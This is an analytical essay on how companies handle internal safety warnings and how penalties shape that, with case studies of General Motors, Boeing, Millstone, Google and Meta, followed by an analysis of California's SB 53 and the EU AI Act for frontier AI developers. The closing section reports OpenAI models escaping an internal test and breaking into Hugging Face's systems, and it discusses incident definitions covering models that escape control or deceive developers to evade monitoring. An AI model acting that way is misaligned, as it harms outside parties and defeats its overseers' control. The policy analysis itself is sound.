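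Giving the company as much protection as the engineer would be risky. If a regulator couldn't use anything learned from a report, a manufacturer might report a known defect mainly to keep the evidence out of court. A safer rule would protect the engineer from punishment for an honest mistake but still require the company to recall the heater and pay for the harm. As in Arlen's model, the company would still have a motive to avoid finding evidence against itself, so the regulator would also need to require the tests.

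Aviation reports could also go to NASA, an existing independent agency with enough expertise to understand them and no power to punish the people who made them. A company hotline sends reports back to the company, even when an outside firm answers the phone. A consumer safety regulator is independent, but it imposes fines, which may make staff hesitate to mention their own part in a problem.

A fixed deadline for a reply could help people who expect nothing to happen if they report. Suppose the heater maker must tell the engineer within 30 days what it decided and why. She would then know when to go to a regulator, and the manager couldn't leave her report unanswered until after the launch. The company should have to give reasons because it could otherwise meet the deadline with just a polite letter.

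Reports can also go straight to the board. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires the audit committees of listed American companies to run a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' concerns about accounting. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* counts 244 companies that have admitted since 2008 that their policy or hotline was missing or inadequate. A similar channel for food safety at Blue Bell Creameries could have brought the listeria reports to the board without going through the managers who decided what it heard.

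But directors can't read every report. Stubben and Welch's data contain almost 2,000 per company on average, including minor complaints such as broken thermostats. Someone other than the manager whose launch could be delayed should sort them. One solution is to send the board only the safety reports that the company hasn't resolved by the deadline. Directors who receive such a report would find it much harder to claim they didn't know about the problem, and some boards may not want these reports for that reason unless the law requires them.

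## Inquiry reports and court records from General Motors, Boeing, Millstone, Google and Meta

After a disaster, investigators who can read emails and question staff can often trace a single warning from the person who noticed the hazard to the point where it stopped being passed on. A count of hotline reports doesn't show what happened to each report.

| | General Motors | Boeing | Millstone nuclear plant |
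|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An ignition switch that could cut the power and disable the airbags | Flight software that could push an aircraft's nose down | Refuelling that went beyond the plant's safety analysis |
| Who knew | Engineers, later managers and company lawyers | Engineers and technical pilots | An engineer and his managers |
| Where the warning stopped | In committees, then in a stalled recall investigation | Before it reached the regulator | With managers, and at first with the regulator |
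| Main penalty | $35 million civil penalty and $900 million forfeiture | $243.6 million criminal penalty | A shutdown that lasted until the regulator was satisfied |
| Individuals | Fifteen left the company | A jury acquitted the one pilot tried | New managers took over the nuclear business |

Most of these records exist because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often penalties work. Suppose regulators penalise 100 companies, of which 90 improve and ten cause a second disaster. The inquiries would cover those ten, and someone who read only inquiry reports would conclude that penalties always fail. Hindsight can also make the records misleading, because the investigator knows which warning was right, while the manager who received it may have had fifty others that came to nothing.

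### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. General Motors acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the airbags from inflating. DW's *GM deal with investigators* (2015) puts the number of deaths linked to the defect at 124.

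General Motors admitted most of the facts about its ignition switch in a statement attached to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The engineer in charge of the switch approved it in 2002, although the supplier's tests had shown that it fell below General Motors' standard. He told the supplier that he was "tired of the switch from hell". Customers, employees and journalists soon reported stalls, and in 2005 two safety executives drove a Cobalt and confirmed that a knee could turn the car off.

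Many people therefore knew about the stalling. But the engineers investigating it in 2004 and 2005 didn't understand that the airbags would also fail, according to *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). Valukas was the lawyer General Motors hired to find out why the recall took so long. Because the engineers thought of stalling as an inconvenience, they asked whether a repair was worth the money. They rejected a redesigned key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. One manager argued unsuccessfully that losing the power steering and brakes was dangerous enough to justify a repair at any price.

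Other employees had understood since at least 2001 that cutting the power would disable the airbags. Employees in different departments therefore each had half of the explanation, but outsiders were the first to connect the halves. In February 2007, a police officer in Wisconsin suggested the link in a report on a fatal crash, and researchers at Indiana University did the same two months later.

The engineer who had approved the switch made it harder for his colleagues to find the fault. In 2006, he authorised a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number. Investigators later couldn't explain why airbags failed in the older cars and worked in the newer ones. When they asked him, he denied making any relevant change.

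Valukas found in his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) that a February 2005 notice mentioned stalling and advised customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings, but that the company sent it only to dealers. The company admitted that a senior manager had kept the word "stall" out of a later bulletin to avoid attracting the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. As a result, a dealer who searched for "stall" wouldn't find it. Only about 430 customers received the small key insert the bulletin recommended.

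### Twenty months after the engineers understood

In March 2012, engineers visited a scrapyard to look for an electrical fault in crashed Cobalts. One of them noticed how little effort it took to turn the key. They measured the force with scales from a fishing tackle shop and found that it was unusually low. The next day, an electrical engineer told his boss that the ignition switch was probably the cause. That same day, his boss told the manager who ran safety investigations and the company's safety lawyer.

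This warning quickly passed the levels of the company where many others had stopped, but then stalled for about 20 months. The responsible managers kept the matter outside the normal recall process while they looked for a complete explanation, an affordable repair and enough spare parts. The fifteenth death the company acknowledged happened during this delay. In July 2012, a newly hired lawyer asked why there had been no recall. Colleagues answered that the engineers were still working on a solution, and the lawyer took this to mean that the legal department had done all it could.

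Before 2012, a shared database of crashes, complaints and repairs might have exposed the hazard years earlier. By the summer of 2012, the people who could start a recall had the information, so another hotline would have added little. They needed a deadline they couldn't postpone. The law required the company to tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a defect affected safety, so managers could postpone the deadline by postponing the decision.

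The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes a habit that employees called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. GM had so many committees that a manager could truthfully say somebody else was reviewing the problem.

Lawsuits had mixed effects at General Motors. Outside lawyers warned the company that juries might award punitive damages because it had left the problem alone for so long. In 2011, the company's own lawyers took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the safety investigators, who then assigned someone to the case, but he made little progress in more than six months. Meanwhile, the company settled a claim over the death of a nursing student in Tennessee, three months after an engineer had told its lawyers that an ignition anomaly had disabled her airbags.

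The threat of damages alone produced a meeting and a settlement but no recall. Another lawsuit had more effect, because the plaintiffs' expert took the switches apart in 2013 and found that they had changed. General Motors still took ten more months to recall the cars. ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, lists among the legal department's failings that it didn't raise important safety issues with more senior attorneys. Lawyers who see crash claims from across the country can be among the first to notice a pattern, but their job is usually to close each claim.

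### Sixty-odd words to avoid

A 2008 General Motors training session for some engineers included advice on how to write about problems. The slides, attached to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), list words to avoid in reports and presentations, including "deathtrap", "Hindenburg" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also "defect", "dangerous", "safety" and "problem". Engineers were to write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

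The reason is fairly clear from the slides, which reproduce newspaper headlines about recalls and a DaimlerChrysler memo that lawyers had used against that company at trial. According to another slide, 34% of the safety comments from employees who drove company cars contained inappropriate language. It gives "Dangerous... almost caused accident" as an example of an unhelpful comment.

Some of the advice was sensible. An engineer can learn much more from "The wipers ran for three seconds and then stopped for seven minutes" than from "scary". The slides also included an instruction to follow up any risk staff identified. But a good report needs both the measurement and the judgement that someone could get hurt, and the training discouraged staff from including that judgement. It was missing at General Motors, where the engineers knew the car stalled but didn't class it as a safety matter.

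Some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any, according to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, which quotes Valukas's report. Valukas called this belief an urban myth. A company can discourage staff from writing things down without forbidding it, for example by giving them a presentation on memos that led to lost lawsuits.

### What General Motors paid and what it changed

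The law set a civil penalty of up to $7,000 for each car that General Motors failed to report. For the 2.19 million recalled cars, that would have come to more than $15 billion, but the law capped the total for a related series of violations at $35 million, or about $16 a car. The company paid the maximum in May 2014. A manager who knew the law in 2012 could have worked out that this penalty was less than the cost of almost any recall. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone did, and relying on that comparison would have been foolish because lawsuits and criminal charges cost far more.

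General Motors forfeited $900 million under its 2015 deferred prosecution agreement, or about $410 a car. Prosecutors charged the company with fraud and with concealing the defect. They couldn't charge it just for failing to report the defect, because Congress had attached no criminal penalty to that duty. The lack of a penalty also protected individuals at General Motors, since prosecutors would have had to prove that a particular person schemed to conceal or defraud. The Gree executives went to prison under a law that made it a crime not to report.

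Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal* (2015) reports that no employee faced charges on the day of the agreement. None was charged later. Mary Barra, the chief executive, said that 15 people had lost their jobs and that the company had disciplined five others. Dismissal by their employer was the only serious penalty for the people involved.

Customers hardly punished General Motors. Michigan Public (2015) reports that the company's American sales rose 5.3% in 2014, the year of the scandal. General Motors also recalled more than 30 million vehicles that year. Many had other faulty ignition switches, so once the company started looking, it found many problems it had previously missed or tolerated.

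The conditions attached to the penalties addressed the company's failures more directly than the payments did. NHTSA barred General Motors from delaying a recall decision on the grounds that it hadn't yet found the precise cause or a remedy, as it had done in 2012 and 2013. The company also had to strengthen a process for employees to report safety concerns, enforce a ban on retaliation, and disavow parts of the 2008 training. These duties continued after the rest of the order expired. Under the criminal agreement, an outside monitor checked whether analyses from lawsuits reached the people who decide on recalls, and employees could call the monitor anonymously. The monitor could review procedures but had no authority over the design of the cars.

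General Motors called its new reporting programme Speak Up For Safety. Jeff Boyer, the company's vice president for vehicle safety, said the programme had received and answered hundreds of concerns, according to Automotive Fleet. This shows that employees used it. To judge whether it worked, one would need to know how many concerns were real hazards, how quickly the company acted on them, and how many hazards it learned of only from a crash.

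Most of what outsiders know about this case comes from the company's own investigation. Valukas and his colleagues interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected 41 million documents, but the same lawyers also represented General Motors in the deferred prosecution agreement. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that he had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims about the recalled cars and had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker switch. Many of those claims may have had nothing to do with the switch. The complaint about the 2001 decision is harder to dismiss, because choosing a better part then could have prevented everything that followed.

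### Boeing's first penalty

The shareholders' lawsuit against Boeing's directors arose from two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Investigators for a committee of the House of Representatives found that some employees had recognised parts of the danger years earlier. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated, and he judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked in an email whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Several engineers who knew of the simulator result were authorised to act for the FAA, the aviation regulator, while employed by Boeing, which wanted the aircraft approved. They didn't report the result to the FAA.

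The criminal case was about a much narrower failure. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, discovered in a simulator in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than he had told the FAA. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted in January 2021 that its technical pilots had then kept the change from the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. As a result, the manuals and training left out MCAS.

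The deferred prosecution agreement cost Boeing about $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines and the families of the dead, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million. Prosecutors accepted that the misconduct wasn't widespread and that senior management hadn't facilitated it, and they didn't require an independent monitor.

Prosecutors then put Forkner on trial. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had changed the software without telling him and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. No other Boeing employee faced criminal charges over the crashes. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, had lost his job in December 2019 but left with pay and benefits worth about $62 million. He later paid $1 million to settle the SEC's claim that he had misled investors.

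Boeing admitted a fraud for which no individual was convicted. The acquittal doesn't prove that the admission was false, since a jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt and a company may have many reasons to settle. But it does show that prosecutors can overlook design decisions when they explain a design failure by what one or two people concealed. Forkner could have told the FAA more about the software, but he didn't decide to make it depend on one sensor.

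### What had changed by 2024

After the crashes, Congress set up a panel of experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety. Employees were unsure how to use the company's reporting systems, and some doubted that these would protect them from retaliation. The panel also found that Boeing had reorganised the staff who act for the FAA, where earlier warnings had stopped. The change gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with these staff or retaliate against them, but some opportunities remained.

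By then, the company had had another accident. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing workers had removed the panel in the factory to repair rivets. Nobody recorded the removal, and the aircraft left the factory without four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers.

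In May 2024, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to put in place and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disagreed. The prosecutors' finding concerned fraud controls, not the missing bolts, but it suggests a weakness in the first penalty. The agreement punished Boeing for deceiving a regulator, and its conditions mostly addressed deception. A programme that met all of them might have prevented another misleading statement to the FAA and still not stopped a mechanic in Renton from removing a panel without recording it.

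The second accident alone doesn't show that the agreement achieved nothing, because nobody knows how Boeing would have behaved without it. The panel's interviews, which are better evidence, showed that some employees still didn't trust the systems for reporting safety concerns three years after the agreement.

The criminal case ended without a conviction. Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because of its process for choosing a monitor. In May 2025, the Justice Department offered a non-prosecution agreement instead. Boeing committed more than $1.1 billion, including more money for the families and $455 million for safety and compliance, and accepted an outside consultant in place of a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he did not believe the agreement served the public interest. Relatives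 of the dead challenged the dismissal.

The grounding of the aircraft cost Boeing far more than the criminal penalty did. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States, and in January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, over 70 times the penalty of the following year. After the panel blew out, the FAA also stopped Boeing from increasing production until the agency was satisfied with quality. This gave the FAA continuing leverage over Boeing that the prosecutors lacked.

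### Millstone and permission to restart

At the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, a regulator used the same kind of power to change how a company treated employees who raised concerns. In 1992, George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, noticed that workers moved all of a reactor's fuel into a storage pool at once during refuelling. The pool's safety analysis assumed that they would normally move only part of it. His managers disputed his concern, and in 1995 he took it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's inspector general found that some NRC staff had already known about the practice.

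All three Millstone reactors were shut down by the end of March 1996. In October, the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation. The company also had to pay for an independent team, approved by the NRC, to oversee the work. It couldn't restart a reactor until the NRC was satisfied.

The independent team, Little Harbor Consultants, interviewed employees repeatedly to judge whether they felt free to speak, and the company ran its own workforce surveys. They looked at whether employees would raise concerns, whether line managers resolved those concerns, whether the separate employee concerns programme worked, and whether management could recognise and deal with troubled departments.

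These measures come closer to the problem than a count of violations does, but when a survey is tied to a restart, even employees who distrust the managers may give the answer that reopens the plant, because their jobs depend on it. The interviews were a useful check, as was the handling of actual disputes, from which employees could learn more than from another survey about trust. In 1997, for instance, managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns about valves. The company's own investigation found that the dismissals were wrong, and it set up a group of senior managers to review proposed discipline in advance.

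The NRC allowed one reactor to restart in 1998 and another in 1999, and the company closed the third permanently. New executives had taken over the nuclear business. In 1999, the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including making false statements to the NRC, and agreed to pay $10 million.

The NRC had fined Northeast Utilities $2.1 million in 1997, then a record for the agency, but the shutdown cost the company more than $1 billion. The cost of a shutdown also grows until managers fix the problem, whereas a fine is the same whether they take a month or a year. Suppose a regulator stops the heater maker's sales until the company has investigated and answered the engineer's report, and each day without sales costs $100,000. A manager who sets the report aside for 30 days costs the company $3 million, and his colleagues know he caused the delay. The company also has a reason to want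 the engineer's honest opinion, provided the regulator asks her for it.

Withholding permission also has drawbacks. If a power station closes, its customers may have to pay more for electricity, and workers who did nothing wrong may lose their jobs. A regulator that can only close a plant or leave it alone may hesitate too long, as the NRC arguably did. It also needs enough expertise to tell whether a company has improved or has only learned to give good answers. A regulator can use this power only where a company needs permission. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no regulator approved the Cobalt's ignition switch before General Motors sold the car.

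### Google's deleted chats

The General Motors slides were about wording, but Google also did not keep some of its records. Its internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them, and this continued while the company faced lawsuits that required it to preserve evidence.

The games company Epic sued Google over Google's app store. In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve employees' chats. Google had left each employee to decide which messages might matter to the case, and some employees had asked colleagues to turn off chat history before discussing sensitive subjects. Donato let the jury assume that the lost messages would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic.

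Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, described how the company trained staff to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance". He also criticised employees' habit of copying lawyers into ordinary messages so that the messages might count as confidential legal advice. He declined to punish Google because his decision didn't depend on doing so, but he warned that a company which leaves preserving evidence to its employees does so at its own peril. In 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar view in an online advertising case and also found a sanction unnecessary.

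Google answered that it took its duty to preserve evidence seriously, that it had handed over millions of documents, and that its employees' chats were mostly casual. In 2023, it changed its settings so that employees involved in litigation could no longer turn off chat history.

These were competition cases, and nobody showed that a deleted chat contained a safety warning. But they are good evidence of how a large company can respond to legal risk, because three judges examined the practice and criticised it. Engineers who have learned not to write "market share" will probably also hesitate to write "dangerous" when they see a safety risk.

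They also suggest a remedy. If a company isn't penalized in court for deleting messages, it is safer deleting any that might be embarrassing. Donato's instruction to the jury made deleting them risky too. Such an instruction works only if a judge is willing to give it, and only for records the company had a duty to keep. It can't recover conversations that employees deliberately held in person.

### Meta's research on young people

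The same problem is larger with research, because a company has to decide whether to create the evidence at all. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave journalists and regulators internal studies of how Instagram affected teenagers. States, school districts and families have since sued the company, now called Meta, relying partly on its own research.

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had responded by restricting research on its virtual reality products. They said lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked studies of harm to children. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his superiors ordered the recording and notes deleted.

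Meta called the allegations nonsense and said the researchers had chosen documents selectively to create a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies at its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being. It also pointed out that privacy laws require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without parental consent.

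The privacy argument is valid, but a company could address it by removing a child's name and keeping the finding. The number of studies doesn't refute the allegation, because the researchers complained that they couldn't ask particular questions. A company could approve 180 studies and still refuse one that would show how many children under 13 use its headsets.

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams in Washington, D.C. ruled that Meta couldn't withhold certain communications as legal advice. She found reason to believe that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. Meta said that the exchanges were routine and that it had deleted no research findings. The ruling covered only which documents the other side could see, not whether Meta had broken the law.

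Court filings made public the following month describe a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The school districts suing Meta say the company ended the project because it disliked the result. Meta says it did so because the method was flawed. That objection has some basis, since people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report that they do. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company stopped a study because of its method or its result. It would be easier if the company had to register the design in advance and publish the result along with its criticisms of the study.

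Meta's critics describe strategic ignorance driven by legal risk, as in Arlen's model. In the moral wiggle room experiment, the motive may instead have been the wish to feel decent. If the critics are right, Haugen's disclosures informed the public about research Meta had already done, but may have reduced what the company was willing to study afterward.

The same lawsuits put less pressure on a competitor that never studied the question, because it has no damaging findings to hand over. Protecting all internal research from courts would remove that advantage, but it would also let a company hide what it knows, as General Motors did for 20 months. If every large platform had to carry out specified studies and give the results to a regulator, plaintiffs would keep their evidence and companies would no longer gain an advantage by not doing the research.

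## What the laws on AI developers can penalise, and their first enforcement

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish some of what they know about the dangers of their models. The law covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before counts as "large" and has extra duties.

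In its January 2026 analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only one large frontier developer, OpenAI. There are probably more now, since developers keep training bigger models.

### What California can fine a developer for

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and must follow that framework. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report on the model's risks. It must report any critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

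Kodama and Chen's guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), quotes the penalty clause. A large developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, doesn't report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. The developer can therefore be penalised for concealing an incident or breaking a promise, but not for the incident itself. The clause mentions no director, manager or employee, so executives who behaved like those at Gree would not risk prison under it.

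Because companies write their own frameworks, the clause can punish an ambitious promise more than a modest one. For example, a developer breaks the law if it promises that outsiders will test every model and then misses one, but a rival that promises only to "consider" outside testing can legally do none.

### The fines compared with revenue

The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, or about $76,000 a minute. The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher maximum fine than SB 53, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models.

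| Maximum penalty | Amount for a company with $40 billion in revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower | $10,000 | 8 seconds |
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

The European figure is based on the previous financial year's turnover, so for a fast-growing company it is a smaller share of current turnover. If turnover doubles in a year, 3% of last year's turnover is 1.5% of this year's.

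A developer deciding whether to skip a safety assessment would compare the fine with the cost of a delay. Suppose a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 1%, or $400 million a year, and the assessment would take a week. Waiting would cost about $7.7 million in revenue, nearly eight times the maximum fine for one violation. In Becker's model, the fine would not deter this company even if the state were certain to discover the violation.

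However, the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied responded much more to whether a regulator fined anyone than to the size of the fine. An SB 53 penalty would also be a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules, which customers and investors might take more seriously than a $1 million fine. Nobody yet knows how much such a finding would matter to an AI developer.

### Which employees may report a danger

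SB 53 also expands protection for employees who report problems, whatever the size of the fine. California already protected employees who report violations of the law, so when SB 53 made safety frameworks binding, that protection extended to employees who report that their company has broken its framework. The new law also protects some employees who report a danger even if no one has broken the law.

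| Person | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct it |
| Any employee with a California contract | A violation of SB 53 or any other state or federal law | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it |
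| Contractor or outside evaluator | Neither provision protects them | — |

Employees need "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, so the law protects someone who makes a sensible mistake.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition clearly includes a tester who checks whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. It is less clear whether it includes an employee who guards the company's computers. LawAI points out that a critical safety incident can involve stolen model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. A broad reading could therefore cover everyone in information security, but a narrow reading might cover only part of the safety team.

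Frontier developers must give covered employees clear notice of their rights, so each developer has to decide which employees it considers covered. An engineer who gets no notice has reason to wonder whether the law protects her. Developers also can't use nondisclosure agreements or other contracts to stop covered employees from making these reports, which removes one reason for silence.

### How bad the danger must be

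A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
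- escape the control of its developer or user

If a person tells a model to attack hospital computers, the second category does not cover the resulting deaths, however many there are. It may also not cover hundreds of deaths that a model contributes to one at a time, because no single incident reaches the threshold.

After a worrying test result, a tester might think there is a 2% chance that somebody could use the model to kill several hundred people. The statute doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as "material", so she can't be sure that it would protect her if she reported it. Detert and Edmondson found that employees already tend to think they need solid data before they speak up, and a high legal threshold gives them another reason to wait. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of a significant danger to even one person, according to LawAI.

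She may be safer reporting a broken promise. If the framework commits the company to a particular test and her manager skips it, she can report that without estimating how many people might die. A detailed framework therefore gives employees more that they can safely report and the state more that it can penalise.

### From an anonymous report to the board

Large developers must run an internal reporting channel. It works like this:

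1. A covered employee believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger, or that it has violated SB 53, and reports this anonymously.
2. The company updates her every month on its investigation and what it has done.
3. Every quarter, the company tells its board about the reports and its responses.

She can also go straight to the attorney general, without using the channel first.

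The monthly updates are useful to employees who stay silent because they expect nothing to happen, as a quarter of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees did. The quarterly report brings warnings to directors without relying on managers who might have softened or stopped them. At Blue Bell Creameries, by contrast, managers decided whether the board heard about listeria. The report also makes it harder for directors of a developer incorporated in Delaware to argue that they knew of no warning signs, so SB 53 may expose them to liability under the duty of oversight, although it does not fine them.

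Three months is long enough for a developer to release a new model, though. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. If a tester raised a concern just after a board report, the model could be on sale before directors heard about the concern.

An employee may use the channel if she is acting in good faith, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. If she reports a vague suspicion and her manager works out who sent it, she may have no claim even if she used the channel correctly. This could discourage the secondhand and incomplete reports that Welch and Stubben found especially useful.

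An employee who does qualify can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Such a lawsuit is a much greater threat to the company than the $10,000 penalty, but she has to bring it herself and may wait a long time for the result.

The law gives developers one good reason to share information with staff. Employees may go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that the company has failed to report an incident. If the company did report the incident, it can avoid such a complaint by telling employees that it did.

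What happens after a warning leaves the company is much less clear. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a developer change anything, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the developer has broken no law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could keep Millstone shut until it was satisfied, whereas if an employee warns California about a dangerous but lawful model, there may be nobody with the power to delay it.

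### Evaluators and other people outside the payroll

AI developers often hire outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, so the person who discovers that a model can help make a weapon may be a contractor or work for an evaluation company. SB 53 protects neither, whether they report the danger or help a government investigation. A contractor who works full time for one developer might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would have to speak up before knowing whether she was protected.

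An evaluation company has its own reason to stay quiet about dangers, because the developer can hire a different evaluator next time. A ban on dismissing employees would not protect evaluators. The law would also have to forbid developers from ending an evaluator's contract or cutting off its access to their models in retaliation for reporting a danger.

New York's general whistleblower law does cover contractors. The state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar to SB 53, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and write more detailed frameworks. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect both contractors and employees nationwide.

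### What Europe adds

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Most of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have signed the safety chapter of a code of practice that sets out how to comply. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate its compliance another way.

Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who learns about serious risks through work for the company and informs the authorities. On a natural reading, this includes a hired evaluator. But it is a promise by the developer, and Kodama and Chen describe enforceable rights only for employees whose contracts are under EU law. A researcher with a Californian contract would have to rely on California's rules.

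The code also covers a company's internal workings in more detail than SB 53 does. Developers must have qualified outsiders evaluate a new model unless it is similar to one already judged safe, and the code recommends giving these evaluators at least 20 business days. A company must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The report must include the root cause and the chain of events, which took investigators years to establish at General Motors.

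Another provision requires that staff who manage risk be independent and have an incentive to estimate it correctly. This would stop the heater maker from tying its safety engineer's bonus to the launch date. It would not necessarily change the bonus of the manager who decides whether to launch.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. In September 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

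In May, OpenAI had published a framework to comply with SB 53. The company promised to assess each new model in four areas: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each area, and the tier would determine which precautions it took. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

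OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how those practices align with legal requirements. This is a reasonable answer for cyber offence, where OpenAI had given Astra its highest rating. The answer is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older framework contains no assessment of that risk.

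If a court counted one violation per release, the maximum fine would be $3 million. If it counted one for each missing tier, four per release, the 12 violations would carry a maximum fine of $12 million, which OpenAI earns in a little over two and a half hours.

Outsiders could find this omission by reading the documents published with each model. If OpenAI had instead published a low tier that its own tests contradicted, only someone who had seen the tests could have exposed it. SB 53 would protect that person if they were an employee.

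### Incidents that the law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Politico. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack.

The definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

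The 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The law is meant to produce information, but Arlen's problem applies to it too. A deadline that begins with discovery does nothing to make a company look for incidents, and a company that monitors its models less will have fewer to report.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. The monitoring requirement would improve on the existing law because developers could no longer avoid the duty to report incidents by not looking for them.

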